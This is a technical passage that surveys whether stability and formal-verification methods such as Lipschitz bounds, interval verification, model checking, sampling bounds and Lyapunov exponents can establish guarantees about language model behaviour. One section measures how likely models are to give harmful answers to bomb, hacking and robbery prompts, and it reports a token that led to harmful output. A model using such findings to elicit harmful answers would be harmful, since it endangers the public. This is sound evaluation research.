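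Distances between embeddings are easy to compute but need correction, because the embeddings of trained models cluster in a narrow cone and even unrelated sentences can receive high similarity scores. Tacheny rescales the scores with a curve fitted to sentence pairs that people had rated, and the rescaled scores have a rank correlation of about 0.86 with human judgement. He adds that his classification of loops depends only on the order of the similarities, so it would not change under any rescaling that preserves that order.

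A contraction proof depends on the ratios between distances as well as their order. Suppose the distance between two runs halves at each step, going 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Another scale that keeps the same order could give 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The distance still shrinks on this scale, but the ratio of each distance to the previous one approaches 1, so no fixed factor below 1 covers every step. The same runs therefore satisfy the contraction condition on one scale and violate it on the other.

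Because the state grows with each token, the choice of distance measure matters even more. If two runs differ in every tenth token, the number of differing tokens grows without limit, while their share stays at 10 per cent. Whether the two texts count as diverging or as a constant distance apart therefore depends on which measure is used.

### Why a bounded output proves little

Engineers sometimes use a weaker notion of stability, which requires a bounded input to produce a bounded output. This is a meaningful requirement for an amplifier, because its equations may allow the voltage to grow until a component burns out.

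A language model automatically passes a test that only requires bounded outputs, because its probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and every token comes from a fixed vocabulary. Inside the model, normalisation steps also rescale vectors before the next operation. One common version scales each vector to a length equal to the square root of its number of entries (about 27.7 for 768 entries), then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. A model with random weights that writes gibberish also passes, as does a model that writes threats.

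Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *When control meets large language models*, a survey of work that joins the two fields. They describe the analysis of controllability, observability and stability as a way of "ensuring bounded, reliable outputs" in state-space models, which carry an internal state from token to token. That state could in principle grow without limit, so a proof that it stays bounded would be useful. But the proof would cover only the size of the internal numbers, and reliability depends on the content of the text.

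### How much attention can amplify

The small-gain theorem and contraction both need a bound on how much a system can amplify a difference. Attention is the hardest part of a transformer to bound. At each position, it computes a weighted average of the vectors at all the positions it may read. Each token's weight grows exponentially with the dot product of two vectors, which is large when both are long and point in similar directions.

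Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Their argument works even when each token is a single number. Suppose the tokens are 0, 10 and −10, and the first token, whose value is q, gives each token x a weight proportional to e^(qx). When q is 0, the weights are equal and the average is 0. If q changes to 0.01, the weights shift slightly towards 10 and the average becomes about 0.67, a change 67 times as large as the disturbance. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, the same disturbance moves the average to about 57.5, which is 5,750 times as large. This factor grows without limit as the other tokens move further apart, so no single number bounds it for every input.

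Kim and colleagues also proposed a variant of attention that uses distances instead of dot products and has a Lipschitz constant. Standard attention has one too if the size of its inputs is limited. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the lack of a global constant as a minor matter, since a real model has only finitely many possible inputs. But a stability proof also needs the constant to be small.

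Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large it can get. For the masked attention of text generators, in which each token reads only itself and earlier tokens, they showed that the constant is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

where n is the number of tokens, R is the greatest length of any input vector, and ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are the largest factors by which two learned matrices stretch a vector. With everything else fixed, the bound grows like the square root of n. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 makes it about ten times as large.

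The square root comes from positions that all attend to the same token. Suppose 10,000 positions give nearly all their weight to one word in the instructions, and attention copies that word's vector unchanged. If the vector moves by 0.1, each of the 10,000 outputs also moves by about 0.1. Castin and colleagues measure distance as the square root of the sum of the squared movements, which gives 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, even though no single output moves by more than about 0.1. Part of the growth with context length therefore comes from this way of measuring distance.

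For attention without masking, the paper also proves that some inputs reach this rate of growth, up to a constant factor, at any realistic length for the models it examines. Another of its bounds stops growing with n, but contains a factor of e^(2‖A‖R²). With the values reported for GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model for analysing text, this factor is at least e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷.

On ordinary text, the local constant, which applies near one particular input, grew more slowly than in the worst case. For passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news items, it grew roughly like the fourth root of n, so a hundred times as many tokens would make it about 3 times as large instead of 10. Inputs built to be difficult followed the square root. However, the text sequences had at most 100 tokens, and today's contexts can be thousands of times longer. In the trained version of GPT-2, the constant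 could grow even faster than the square root, apparently because longer inputs came out of normalisation with larger vectors, so R increased along with n.

Using more information about the input can tighten the local bound. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a bound that depends on how each position spreads its attention over the others. It was tighter than earlier bounds on 5,000 images in a large vision transformer with sequences of 196 tokens, although in theory it grows faster with sequence length. Such a bound applies only near the input it was computed for, and each new token changes that input.

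### How bounds multiply across layers

The simplest way to bound a whole model is to multiply the bounds of its layers. With a constant of 1.1 per layer, 80 layers give 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000. With a constant of 2, they give 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, so the bound would allow a difference of 10⁻⁶ in the input to grow to about 10¹⁸ in the output.

This method can never show that a transformer layer shrinks differences. Each layer adds its own output to the vector it received, and the method bounds the constant of a sum by adding the constants of its parts. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), proves both rules. Passing the vector along unchanged has a constant of 1, so a layer whose own computation has a constant of 0.1 gets a bound of 1.1. The true constant can be much smaller than the bound. If a layer computes −0.5x, the sum is x − 0.5x = 0.5x,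 which halves every difference, but the rule for sums gives 1.5.

Multiplying constants across layers has a similar weakness. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they return every vector unchanged, so their actual constant is 1. The product is exact only when each layer stretches most in the direction the previous layer stretched most.

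Errors in the bounds for individual layers also multiply. Luo and colleagues corrected the published Lipschitz constant of the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, from 1 to 1/2. Overestimating by a factor of two in every layer would inflate the product over 80 layers by another factor of about 10²⁴. Computing the whole network's exact constant avoids this error but is NP-hard even for plain networks without attention.

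The gap between bound and behaviour appears in trained models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the size of the weights throughout training to guarantee a bound for the finished model. With 145 million parameters and a bound below 10, their model reached an accuracy of 21 per cent on internet text, against 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model of the same kind. To match the ordinary model, they had to loosen the limits until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside this less constrained model was 160, while the ordinary model produced values up to 148,480. The constrained model was running far from its worst case, which could not be seen from the bound alone.

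Even a good bound on how much the scores can change in one pass through the layers would not carry over to the generation loop, because the program then has to pick a token. If it always picks the token with the highest score, a tiny change in the scores has no effect until a different token ranks first, and then the output jumps to that token. The gain of this step is therefore infinite at a tie. With random sampling, slightly different scores give only slightly different probabilities, but two runs can still pick different tokens. The inputs to the next pass then differ by the full distance between those tokens' embeddings.

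### The long run as a Markov chain

One way to avoid the jumps is to follow probabilities instead of individual texts. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) describe a language model as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. They assume a fixed window of K tokens. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out when a new one enters. A vocabulary of T tokens gives a finite number of possible full windows, Tᴷ.

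This view restores most of the assumptions that text violates. If a vector lists the probability of every possible window, one step of generation multiplies it by a fixed matrix, so the system is linear even though the model is not. The vector always has the same length. There is a standard distance between distributions, the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any event. There is also an equilibrium. At any temperature above zero the softmax gives every token some probability, however small, so the model can get from any full window to any other in K steps. Zekri and colleagues prove that one long-run distribution therefore exists and that the chain approaches it from every prompt. (Farid's warning that the usual results on such distributions do not apply directly concerns a context that keeps growing.)

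The difficulty is time. After n steps, the authors' limit on the remaining difference in any one probability is

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows generated and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. Until the model has generated two full windows the exponent is zero and the limit is 1, which is true of any two probabilities. For a model with a window of 200,000 tokens, the formula gives no information about the first 400,000.

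After that the limit falls extremely slowly. The probabilities of all the full windows add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/Tᴷ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, ε is below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁸, and the limit drops to one half only after more than 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ tokens. The chain may converge much faster than this guarantee, but the matrix is too large to compute, so nobody can check. Zekri and colleagues estimate that the matrix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries.

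A toy model trained on 40 binary digits, with a window of three and only 14 states, was small enough for its behavior to be computed in full. It reached its long-run distribution in about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2. Developers often lower the temperature to make answers more predictable, and in this example lowering it greatly slowed the model's approach to that distribution.

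The argument fails at a temperature of zero, because most tokens have zero probability. It can also fail when the sampler discards unlikely tokens before choosing one, as is common. Different prompts may then lead to different long-run behaviour.

Reaching the long-run distribution would not help a user anyway. The distribution is the same for every prompt, so once a model reaches it, the output no longer depends on the instructions, which amounts to complete drift from them. The distribution also gives a positive probability to every possible full context window, including harmful ones, so a model that ran forever would produce each of them repeatedly. This is true of both safer and less safe models, which differ in how often they produce harmful text within the first few thousand tokens.

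Real conversations also differ from the chain. Many programs keep the system's instructions in the window permanently, so each set of instructions has its own matrix and long-run distribution. The model ends its answer with a special token, usually long before it fills a window. The user then adds a message that the matrix does not describe, and generation starts again from a different state.

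## What can still be proved about a language model?

Nobody can check a language model on every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try all of them. Researchers therefore prove claims about far fewer cases, and the claims get weaker as the models get larger. For a small transformer, they can prove that one output stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of one input. For models with billions of parameters, they study the most likely continuations of a single prompt, or bound the probability of a harmful answer to it.

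### Pushing a set of inputs through the layers

Neural network verification checks whether a property holds for every input in a given set, for example that the highest-scoring next token stays the same. The main method, bound propagation, replaces each input number with an interval and computes, layer by layer, intervals that are certain to contain the results. The property is proved if, within the final intervals, the top token's score always stays above every other token's.

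The intervals tend to be too wide, and the excess builds up with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds these results, the sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats the two results as unrelated and gives −4 to 4.

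A tighter method, CROWN, bounds each output above and below by linear functions of the original inputs, so terms such as x₂ can cancel. It encloses every nonlinear operation between straight lines. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(x + 1), which equals 0.75 at x = 0, where the ReLU equals 0.

CROWN is sound, meaning it never certifies a false property, but it may return "unknown" for a true one. A complete method splits the set of inputs into smaller and smaller pieces until it reaches a definite answer, which can take exponential time. It also needs a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report about 1.5 gigabytes of additional data for one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights. The transformer they ran through a complete verifier had only about 75,000 parameters.

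Softmax is hard to bound tightly because the attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose attention averages two values, 1 and 2, and each token's score may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A verifier that treats the weights as independent computes a range of 0.81 to 2.19 for the average, although an average of 1 and 2 must lie between 1 and 2. The true range is 1.27 to 1.73.

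Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) compute this range exactly in *Vertex-Softmax*. They prove that the lowest average occurs when the tokens with the smallest values have their highest possible scores and all other tokens have their lowest. The method only has to find the cut-off between the two groups, so with 100 tokens it compares 101 candidates instead of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. They also prove that no method can give a tighter range from the score intervals alone, so any improvement requires information about how the scores vary together.

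The tests of the method used small image classifiers, not language models. For a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the share of certified images rose from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent when each pixel could change by up to 0.03. With all ten digits, it rose from 0.1 to only 1.2 per cent. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but most runs used floating-point numbers, which computers round at every step.

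Normalisation is easier to bound, because it fixes the length of each vector. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, keeps every entry in a vector of 768 numbers between about −27.7 and 27.7, before the learned scaling. This stops the intervals from widening without limit as they pass through the layers. But that range contains every value the entry could take for any text, so the bound is the same for a small disturbance as for a different text.

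### Certificates for BERT-tiny and GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. It describes a set of inputs as a centre plus multiples of shared factors, with each factor ranging from −1 to 1. In the example above, x₁ and x₂ would be such factors, and the sum would be exactly 2x₁. The sets can also include products of factors, which suit the dot products in attention.

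The certificates allow every entry of every token's embedding to change by up to ε. Some show that the same token keeps receiving the largest attention weight, and others concern the model's output. The table also gives the share of cases in which a search found no counterexample, which is an upper limit on the share that a correct proof could certify.

| Model and property | ε | Certified | No counterexample found | Basis |
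|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, attention in the second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | Sampled |
| BERT-tiny, positive or negative label for a sentence | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% | Sampled |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), attention in the first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | Proved |
| GPT-2 (124 million), attention in the second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | Sampled |
| GPT-2 (355 million), attention in the second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | Sampled |
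| GPT-2 (124 million), next token among 20 candidates | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% | Sampled |

The last row compares only the 20 highest-scoring tokens. When Zhang and colleagues included the rest of the vocabulary, the number of certified texts fell from 45 to 20 out of 50. Computing time also rises quickly with model size. For the 355-million-parameter model, certifying attention in the second layer took about 45 minutes per text.

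In the table, "sampled" marks results that rest on an estimate instead of a proved bound. For anything beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues replace a stack of layers with a linear approximation and add a remainder to cover its error. A proof needs a remainder at least as large as the error anywhere in the neighbourhood, but they estimate it from sampled points and multiply the estimate by a safety factor, such as 2 for GPT-2's output. They also have a proved bound for the remainder, but in a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. They call all their certified results sound, and a search through 450 cases found no false certificate. But a sample can miss the point with the largest error, so these certificates are strong evidence rather than proofs.

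The neighbourhoods are also tiny. An ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest text with one token swapped. Each neighbourhood therefore contains only one real text, and no text produces the other vectors in it. To cover real variation, Zhang and colleagues also built sets that span five paraphrases of a sentence. The first layer of BERT-tiny has two attention heads, each with its own weights. They certified the most-attended token in 43 to 57 per cent of cases for one head and 0 to 57 per cent for the other.

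Even a full proof of this kind would cover only one pass through the layers, so each new token would need a new certificate. The proof also does not show that the disturbance shrinks, only that it is too small to change this one token. (Interval arithmetic can prove more about some feedback loops, such as that they contain a cycle that repeats exactly.)

### What the TinyLlama certificates cover

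In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) issued certificates for a much larger model, TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers, which Andric calls blocks. A program copies the weights of each block into a simpler format, runs the copy and the original on the same prompts, and records the largest difference between their outputs. The certificate contains this figure and a digital fingerprint of the files, so anyone can repeat the run and confirm the result.

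The main test used ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. Andric describes the certificates as empirical summaries, not guarantees for future inputs. Since the copies have the same weights as the originals, the differences come only from numerical details of the two programs. A small difference therefore shows that the copy is faithful, but it doesn't show whether TinyLlama itself behaves well.

Andric also proved a theorem about the whole model and checked the proof in Lean. If block i of the copy differs from the original by at most εᵢ, and no block stretches distances by more than a factor of Lᵢ, its Lipschitz constant, then the final outputs differ by at most the sum of the εᵢ, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later blocks. The theorem requires these limits to hold for every input, but Andric measured the differences only on the test prompts and assumed the Lipschitz condition.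 The constants are estimated partly from the attention weight matrices. Such estimates also need a limit on the size of the inputs, because dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

The estimated constants for five blocks ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all 21 blocks after the first had the smallest of these constants, the theorem would allow the first block's difference of 0.002 to grow beyond 10¹⁰⁶. The largest difference Andric observed anywhere in the model was about 2.1. In another experiment, Andric weakened part of one block, which changed its output by up to 4.3. Six blocks later, the change had grown about tenfold, to as much as 42, whereas six constants of 160,000 would allow growth by a factor of more than 10³⁰.

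### Checking the likeliest continuations

A different approach examines the model's output text rather than its layers. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token. An answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the tree has about 3 × 10²³ paths after five tokens.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) reduces the tree of possible outputs. At each step, its program, LLMChecker, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or it has kept k of them. It assigns the remaining probability to an end state and does not explore it further. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for a system with finitely many states, then calculates the probability that the text meets a stated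 condition.

One experiment began with the words "The player won because" and followed the next five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral-7B, the probability that the text would lean towards male terms was 3.65 per cent, against 0.3 per cent for female terms. The tree for the male terms had about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check.

These probabilities are exact for the reduced tree but only lower bounds for the full model. If each step keeps 80 per cent of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The other 67 per cent is unexamined, so the true figure for male terms could be as high as 71 per cent. The unexamined share is even larger where 15 tokens fall short of the threshold. A result of zero is therefore weak evidence that something cannot happen. For Gemma-7B, the program calculated zero probability for both male and female terms,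 but Gross and colleagues note that this model produced no useful text for the prompt.

A large lower bound can still be informative. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had at least a 33 per cent chance of closely matching the original text over the next five tokens, compared with 6 per cent for the smaller Gemma-2B.

Checking longer texts requires discarding more of the possible continuations. To reach ten tokens, Gross and colleagues used α = 0.6 and k = 3. Even if three tokens always reached the threshold, this would guarantee coverage of only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, of the probability. The results also depend on the exact prompt. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" led to much higher probabilities of male terms than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock". In the checker's logic, "eventually" here means within the five or ten tokens of the tree, so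 the results do not apply to longer texts.

An automaton, a machine with a finite set of states, could remove the limit on length because different texts can lead to the same state and paths between states can loop. Agarwal and colleagues outline how to approximate a one-layer transformer by a weighted automaton, which attaches a number such as a probability to each move between states. Their procedure fills a table with the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of only two, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The first step, which rewrites attention as a calculation that reads the text token by token, also has a problem, because the calculation needs a vector computed from the last token before it can process the first.

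### An upper bound from sampling

Sampling works for a model of any size and needs no access to its weights. A researcher fixes the prompt, the temperature and the maximum length, draws n independent answers, and counts how many a classifier labels as harmful. The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) turns this count into a range for the true probability of a harmful answer. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*.

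If none of the n answers is harmful, the lower end of the range is zero and the upper end is

1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

where 1 − α is the confidence level. (This α is unrelated to the threshold in LLMChecker.) At 99 per cent confidence α is 0.01, so 1,000 harmless answers give an upper bound of 1 − 0.005^(1/1000), or about 0.53 per cent. The reasoning is that if the true probability were higher than this, a run of 1,000 harmless answers would occur less than once in 200 attempts. A single harmful answer among the 1,000 would change the range to roughly 0.0005 to 0.74 per cent.

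The 99 per cent confidence level means that if the whole experiment were repeated many times, at least 99 per cent of the ranges produced by the method would contain the true probability, although any particular range may not.

An upper bound of 0.53 per cent still allows 5,300 harmful answers in a million replies to the same prompt. To bring the bound down to one in a million, a researcher would need about 5.3 million answers without a single harmful one. (A filter around the model could block some harmful answers, but the guarantee would then concern the filter as well.)

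### A lower bound from part of the tree

When harm is rare, sampling usually finds none and leaves the lower bound on its probability at zero. Nazeri and colleagues instead search the tree of possible answers for harmful paths and add up their probabilities. Suppose the search finds a harmful answer that begins with a token of probability 0.001, followed by tokens whose probabilities multiply to 0.02. This path has probability 0.00002, so the probability of harm is at least 0.002 per cent, whatever the unexplored branches contain. The method assumes that a harmful answer stays harmful however it continues, so the program can stop as soon as an answer becomes harmful and count every continuation.

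A blind search would mostly explore harmless branches. Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, average the model's residual-stream vectors for each group, and use the difference between the averages as a direction associated with harm. The search then favours partial answers that are likely and whose vectors point in this direction. If the direction predicts harm poorly, the search finds fewer harmful paths and the bound is lower but still valid. The bound needs no confidence level because the program reads the probabilities directly from the model.

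The table shows results at temperature 1, with the model choosing only from the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The upper bounds hold with 95 per cent confidence.

| Request in the prompt | Model | Lower bound from search | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for authorised use | Phi-4 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 28.4% |
| Ingredients of the same explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
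| Software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.2% |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 11.9% |

For the bomb prompt, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from about one in 2.5 million to one in 19. The upper bounds are high because each method could use only 1,000 tokens in total, which by the formula corresponds to about 11 to 69 sampled answers. More sampling would lower them with little extra computation. At a temperature of 0.2, the lower bounds were smaller for all four prompts, and the one for the bomb prompt was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

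The search can also reveal how a model fails. In one experiment, the odd token "IAA" was consistently among the ten most likely tokens despite its low probability, and the model gave harmful answers after it. A few dozen random samples would almost certainly have missed this.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers that the model cannot be certified as safe. This follows only if safety means that the probability of a harmful answer is exactly zero, a standard that few models with random sampling could meet. The meaning of the bounds also depends on the classifier, which for the first three prompts marked an answer as harmful if it contained any of three keywords. One answer marked this way warned that hacking is illegal and then named Scapy, a package it described as useful for network-related tasks.

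One way to define stability for a random system is by the probability that it leaves an acceptable region, and these bounds apply to such a probability. But they cover only one prompt, one temperature and answers of at most 128 tokens. If the upper bound of 0.53 per cent held for every turn of a conversation and the turns were independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 500 turns could still be as high as 93 per cent. Real turns are not independent, and escalation can raise the probability of harm from one turn to the next. Each new context would need its own samples, and nobody can list those contexts in advance because they depend on what the user writes.

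## Do small differences grow as a language model runs?

Two runs of a language model can produce different texts from the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. If small differences between the runs grow at a steady rate, the Lyapunov exponent describes that growth and can be used to predict when the runs will diverge. The exponent is the average rate per step at which nearby trajectories separate. It is positive if they move apart and negative if they converge. Motion is chaotic if it has a positive exponent, stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle.

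### Estimating an exponent from two nearly equal runs

A researcher starts two copies of a system a tiny distance d₀ apart, runs both for one step and measures the new distance d₁. The growth in that step is ln(d₁/d₀). The researcher then moves the second copy back to distance d₀ from the first, keeping the direction of the gap, and repeats the procedure. The average of the logarithms is the estimated exponent λ. If the gap is multiplied by 3, 0.5 and 2 in three steps, the logarithms are 1.10, −0.69 and 0.69. Their average is 0.37, which corresponds to growth by a factor of about 1.44 per step.

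Without the rescaling, the estimate would be too low. Suppose λ is 0.3 and the copies start 10⁻⁶ apart. After about 46 steps the gap is as large as the states and stops growing, so an average over 300 steps would give only about 0.05.

The exponent λ can also be used to predict when a rounding error becomes visible. A gap of d₀ grows to d after about ln(d/d₀)/λ steps. Arithmetic with 64-bit numbers has a relative rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶. If λ is 0.3, this error reaches 1 per cent after ln(10¹⁴)/0.3, or about 107, steps. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the error can be 0.4 per cent at the start and reach 1 per cent after about three steps. At this λ, each extra decimal digit of precision delays that point by only about eight steps.

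Rounding can also produce a positive estimate for a system that is not chaotic. If each step adds errors of about 10⁻⁷ to both copies and the researcher sets the gap between them to 10⁻⁸, the errors alone make the gap about 14 times larger. This gives an estimate of about 2.6, even if the system shrinks every difference. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) traced false exponents in models with 70 billion parameters to one normalisation step that ran at lower precision. Repeating the estimate with a different gap reveals the error, because a true exponent does not depend on the gap.

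### Why only finite-time exponents are available

The Lyapunov exponent is defined as a limit in which the initial gap shrinks to zero and the run goes on forever. Farid points out that a stack of layers is too short for such limits, so researchers have to use finite-time versions. The limits don't work for generated text either, because the text ends and two different texts cannot be arbitrarily close.

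A finite-time exponent can have the wrong sign. In the earlier two-variable system with eigenvalues of 0.9, a disturbance grows about 19-fold in ten steps before it dies away, so the exponent over those steps is about +0.3. Over 100 steps it is about −0.04, and in the limit it is ln 0.9, or −0.11. A test on a ten-layer model would give only the first of these figures, because each layer is one step.

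Longer runs can mislead too, because some systems behave chaotically for a long time before they settle. Jones took two random samples of 192 feedback loops that looked chaotic over 300 steps and ran them for 100,000 steps. Sixteen loops in one sample and 49 in the other settled into a repeating cycle, some of them only after tens of thousands of steps.

### Growth from layer to layer

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, adapted the exponent to a stack of layers. If a disturbance of size δ at layer m has size δ′ at layer n, their exponent is ln(δ′/δ)/(n − m). They changed one number in the residual stream of the 40-layer model Qwen2-14B and measured the effect on every number one layer later. In shallow layers most effects were smaller than the disturbance, and in deep layers many were larger. They conclude that the deep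 layers contain chaotic regions.

This evidence is limited. The published results come from one sentence, "Cats are animals", and each number is scored separately, which can hide growth in the vector as a whole. Suppose a disturbance of 0.01 in one number changes all 5,120 numbers in the vector by 0.001 each. Each change is smaller than the original disturbance, but the total length of the change is 0.001 × √5,120, or about 0.07, which is seven times the original disturbance.

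In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tracked the size of the whole disturbance and found a nearly opposite pattern. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, disturbances grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, doubling the initial disturbance doubled its later size, as in a linear system. Both attention and the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately, could stretch disturbances, but normalisation counteracted this. Results were similar in Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

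The size of a disturbance also has to be compared with the size of the vector it disturbs. Li and colleagues found that the vectors grow by about 32 per cent per layer in the first ten layers and by 8 per cent per layer after that, so a disturbance that grows at the same rate stays the same size relative to the vector. Jones found that the two grew at roughly the same rate in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. In two models of about 70 billion parameters, the vectors grew much faster than the disturbance, so it became a smaller and smaller fraction of the vector.

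The exponents of single layers also cannot simply be added up, because one layer may shrink what the previous layer stretched. Farid measured these exponents in the Pythia models and found that training makes each layer stretch disturbances more, while the directions that successive layers stretch become less aligned.

### When two reasoning texts part

Jaca and colleagues also compared whole generated texts. They added a tiny random vector, with a length between 0.00025 and 0.0005, to the embeddings of a prompt and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model generate its reasoning with greedy decoding. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the disturbed and undisturbed runs began with identical tokens. During this phase the distance between their internal vectors could shrink, which gives a negative exponent. When a token first differed, the distance jumped, and the texts then separated quickly until the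 distance stopped growing.

With greedy decoding, a change in the scores affects the text only once a different token ranks first, which is why the text changes in a jump. Because an exponential curve fits such a jump poorly, Jaca and colleagues propose counting the tokens until the first difference rather than offering a general exponent for generated text.

Another test limited how far back the model could attend. With a window of intermediate size, the two runs never diverged, because the disturbed prompt dropped out of the window while both runs were still producing identical tokens. With a large window, the runs did diverge, though later than with a very small one. Attention to the prompt had therefore carried the disturbance forward.

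A threshold can separate nearby inputs without chaos. Rounding to the nearest whole number, which is not chaotic, sends 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1. So the jumps that Jaca and colleagues see as a sign of chaos do not prove it, but their results do show that a difference no reader could detect can change the rest of a text.

### A loop that never picks a token

Jones removed the jumps by studying a loop in which the program feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's usual probabilities, instead of picking one token. Jones calls this average a soft token. If "yes" has probability 0.7 and "no" has probability 0.3, the soft token is 0.7 times the embedding for "yes" plus 0.3 times the embedding for "no". A published reasoning method, Soft Thinking, feeds back similar averages.

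Each soft token takes the place of the previous one after a fixed prompt, so the context never grows. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the model that Jones studied most closely, the state is always a vector x of 896 numbers. One step is

F(x) = Eᵀ · softmax(z(x)/T)

where z(x) contains the scores of all 151,936 tokens and E is the table of their embeddings. The rule stays the same at every step, involves no chance and has a derivative. The loop therefore has the fixed state and fixed rule that ordinary generation lacks. The derivative is

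DF(x) = (1/T) · Σ · J(x)

Here J is the Jacobian of the network, which describes how its final vector responds to a change in x. Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings, a measure of how widely they spread when each token counts according to its probability. (In this form, the equation applies to models that use the same embeddings for input and output.)

An example with two tokens shows how temperature affects the first two factors. The tokens have embeddings of 1 and −1, and the first token's score is higher by 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token has almost all the probability, so the embeddings hardly spread and Σ/T is only 0.002. At 0.5, both tokens have appreciable probability and Σ/T is 0.84. At 10, the tokens are almost equally likely, but dividing by T reduces the result to 0.1. A small difference can therefore grow most easily at moderate temperatures. In four long scans,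 Jones found chaos only between temperatures of about 0.6 and 1.9.

Jones also proved that the loop is a contraction above a certain temperature. But the proof assumes the worst possible stretching at every step, and Jones estimates that the threshold it gives is at least 2,700, more than a thousand times the highest temperature at which those scans found chaos. Jones proved separately that with a direct connection from input to output in place of the network, the loop has a Lyapunov function, so it cannot cycle or become chaotic. The chaos in this model therefore requires the network, even though most of the extra growth Jones measured under steering came from competition between tokens.

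### Where the loop repeats and where it becomes chaotic

Steering means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream to change what a model writes. Jones built a steering vector from the difference between eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones, then tested 262,144 combinations of steering strength and temperature. The loop counted as chaotic if its measured exponent was above 0.001 and it had no cycle of up to 32 steps, which happened in 30 per cent of the combinations. In most of the others, it repeated a short text, such as "is it is it".

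Random vectors of the same length also produced chaos, so the philosophical content was not the cause. Without steering, 11 of 14 models became chaotic at some temperatures. With steering, Llama-3.3-70B became chaotic in 21 per cent of one scan. Every prompt Jones tried on the smallest model produced both repetition and chaos, but the settings that produced them varied greatly between prompts.

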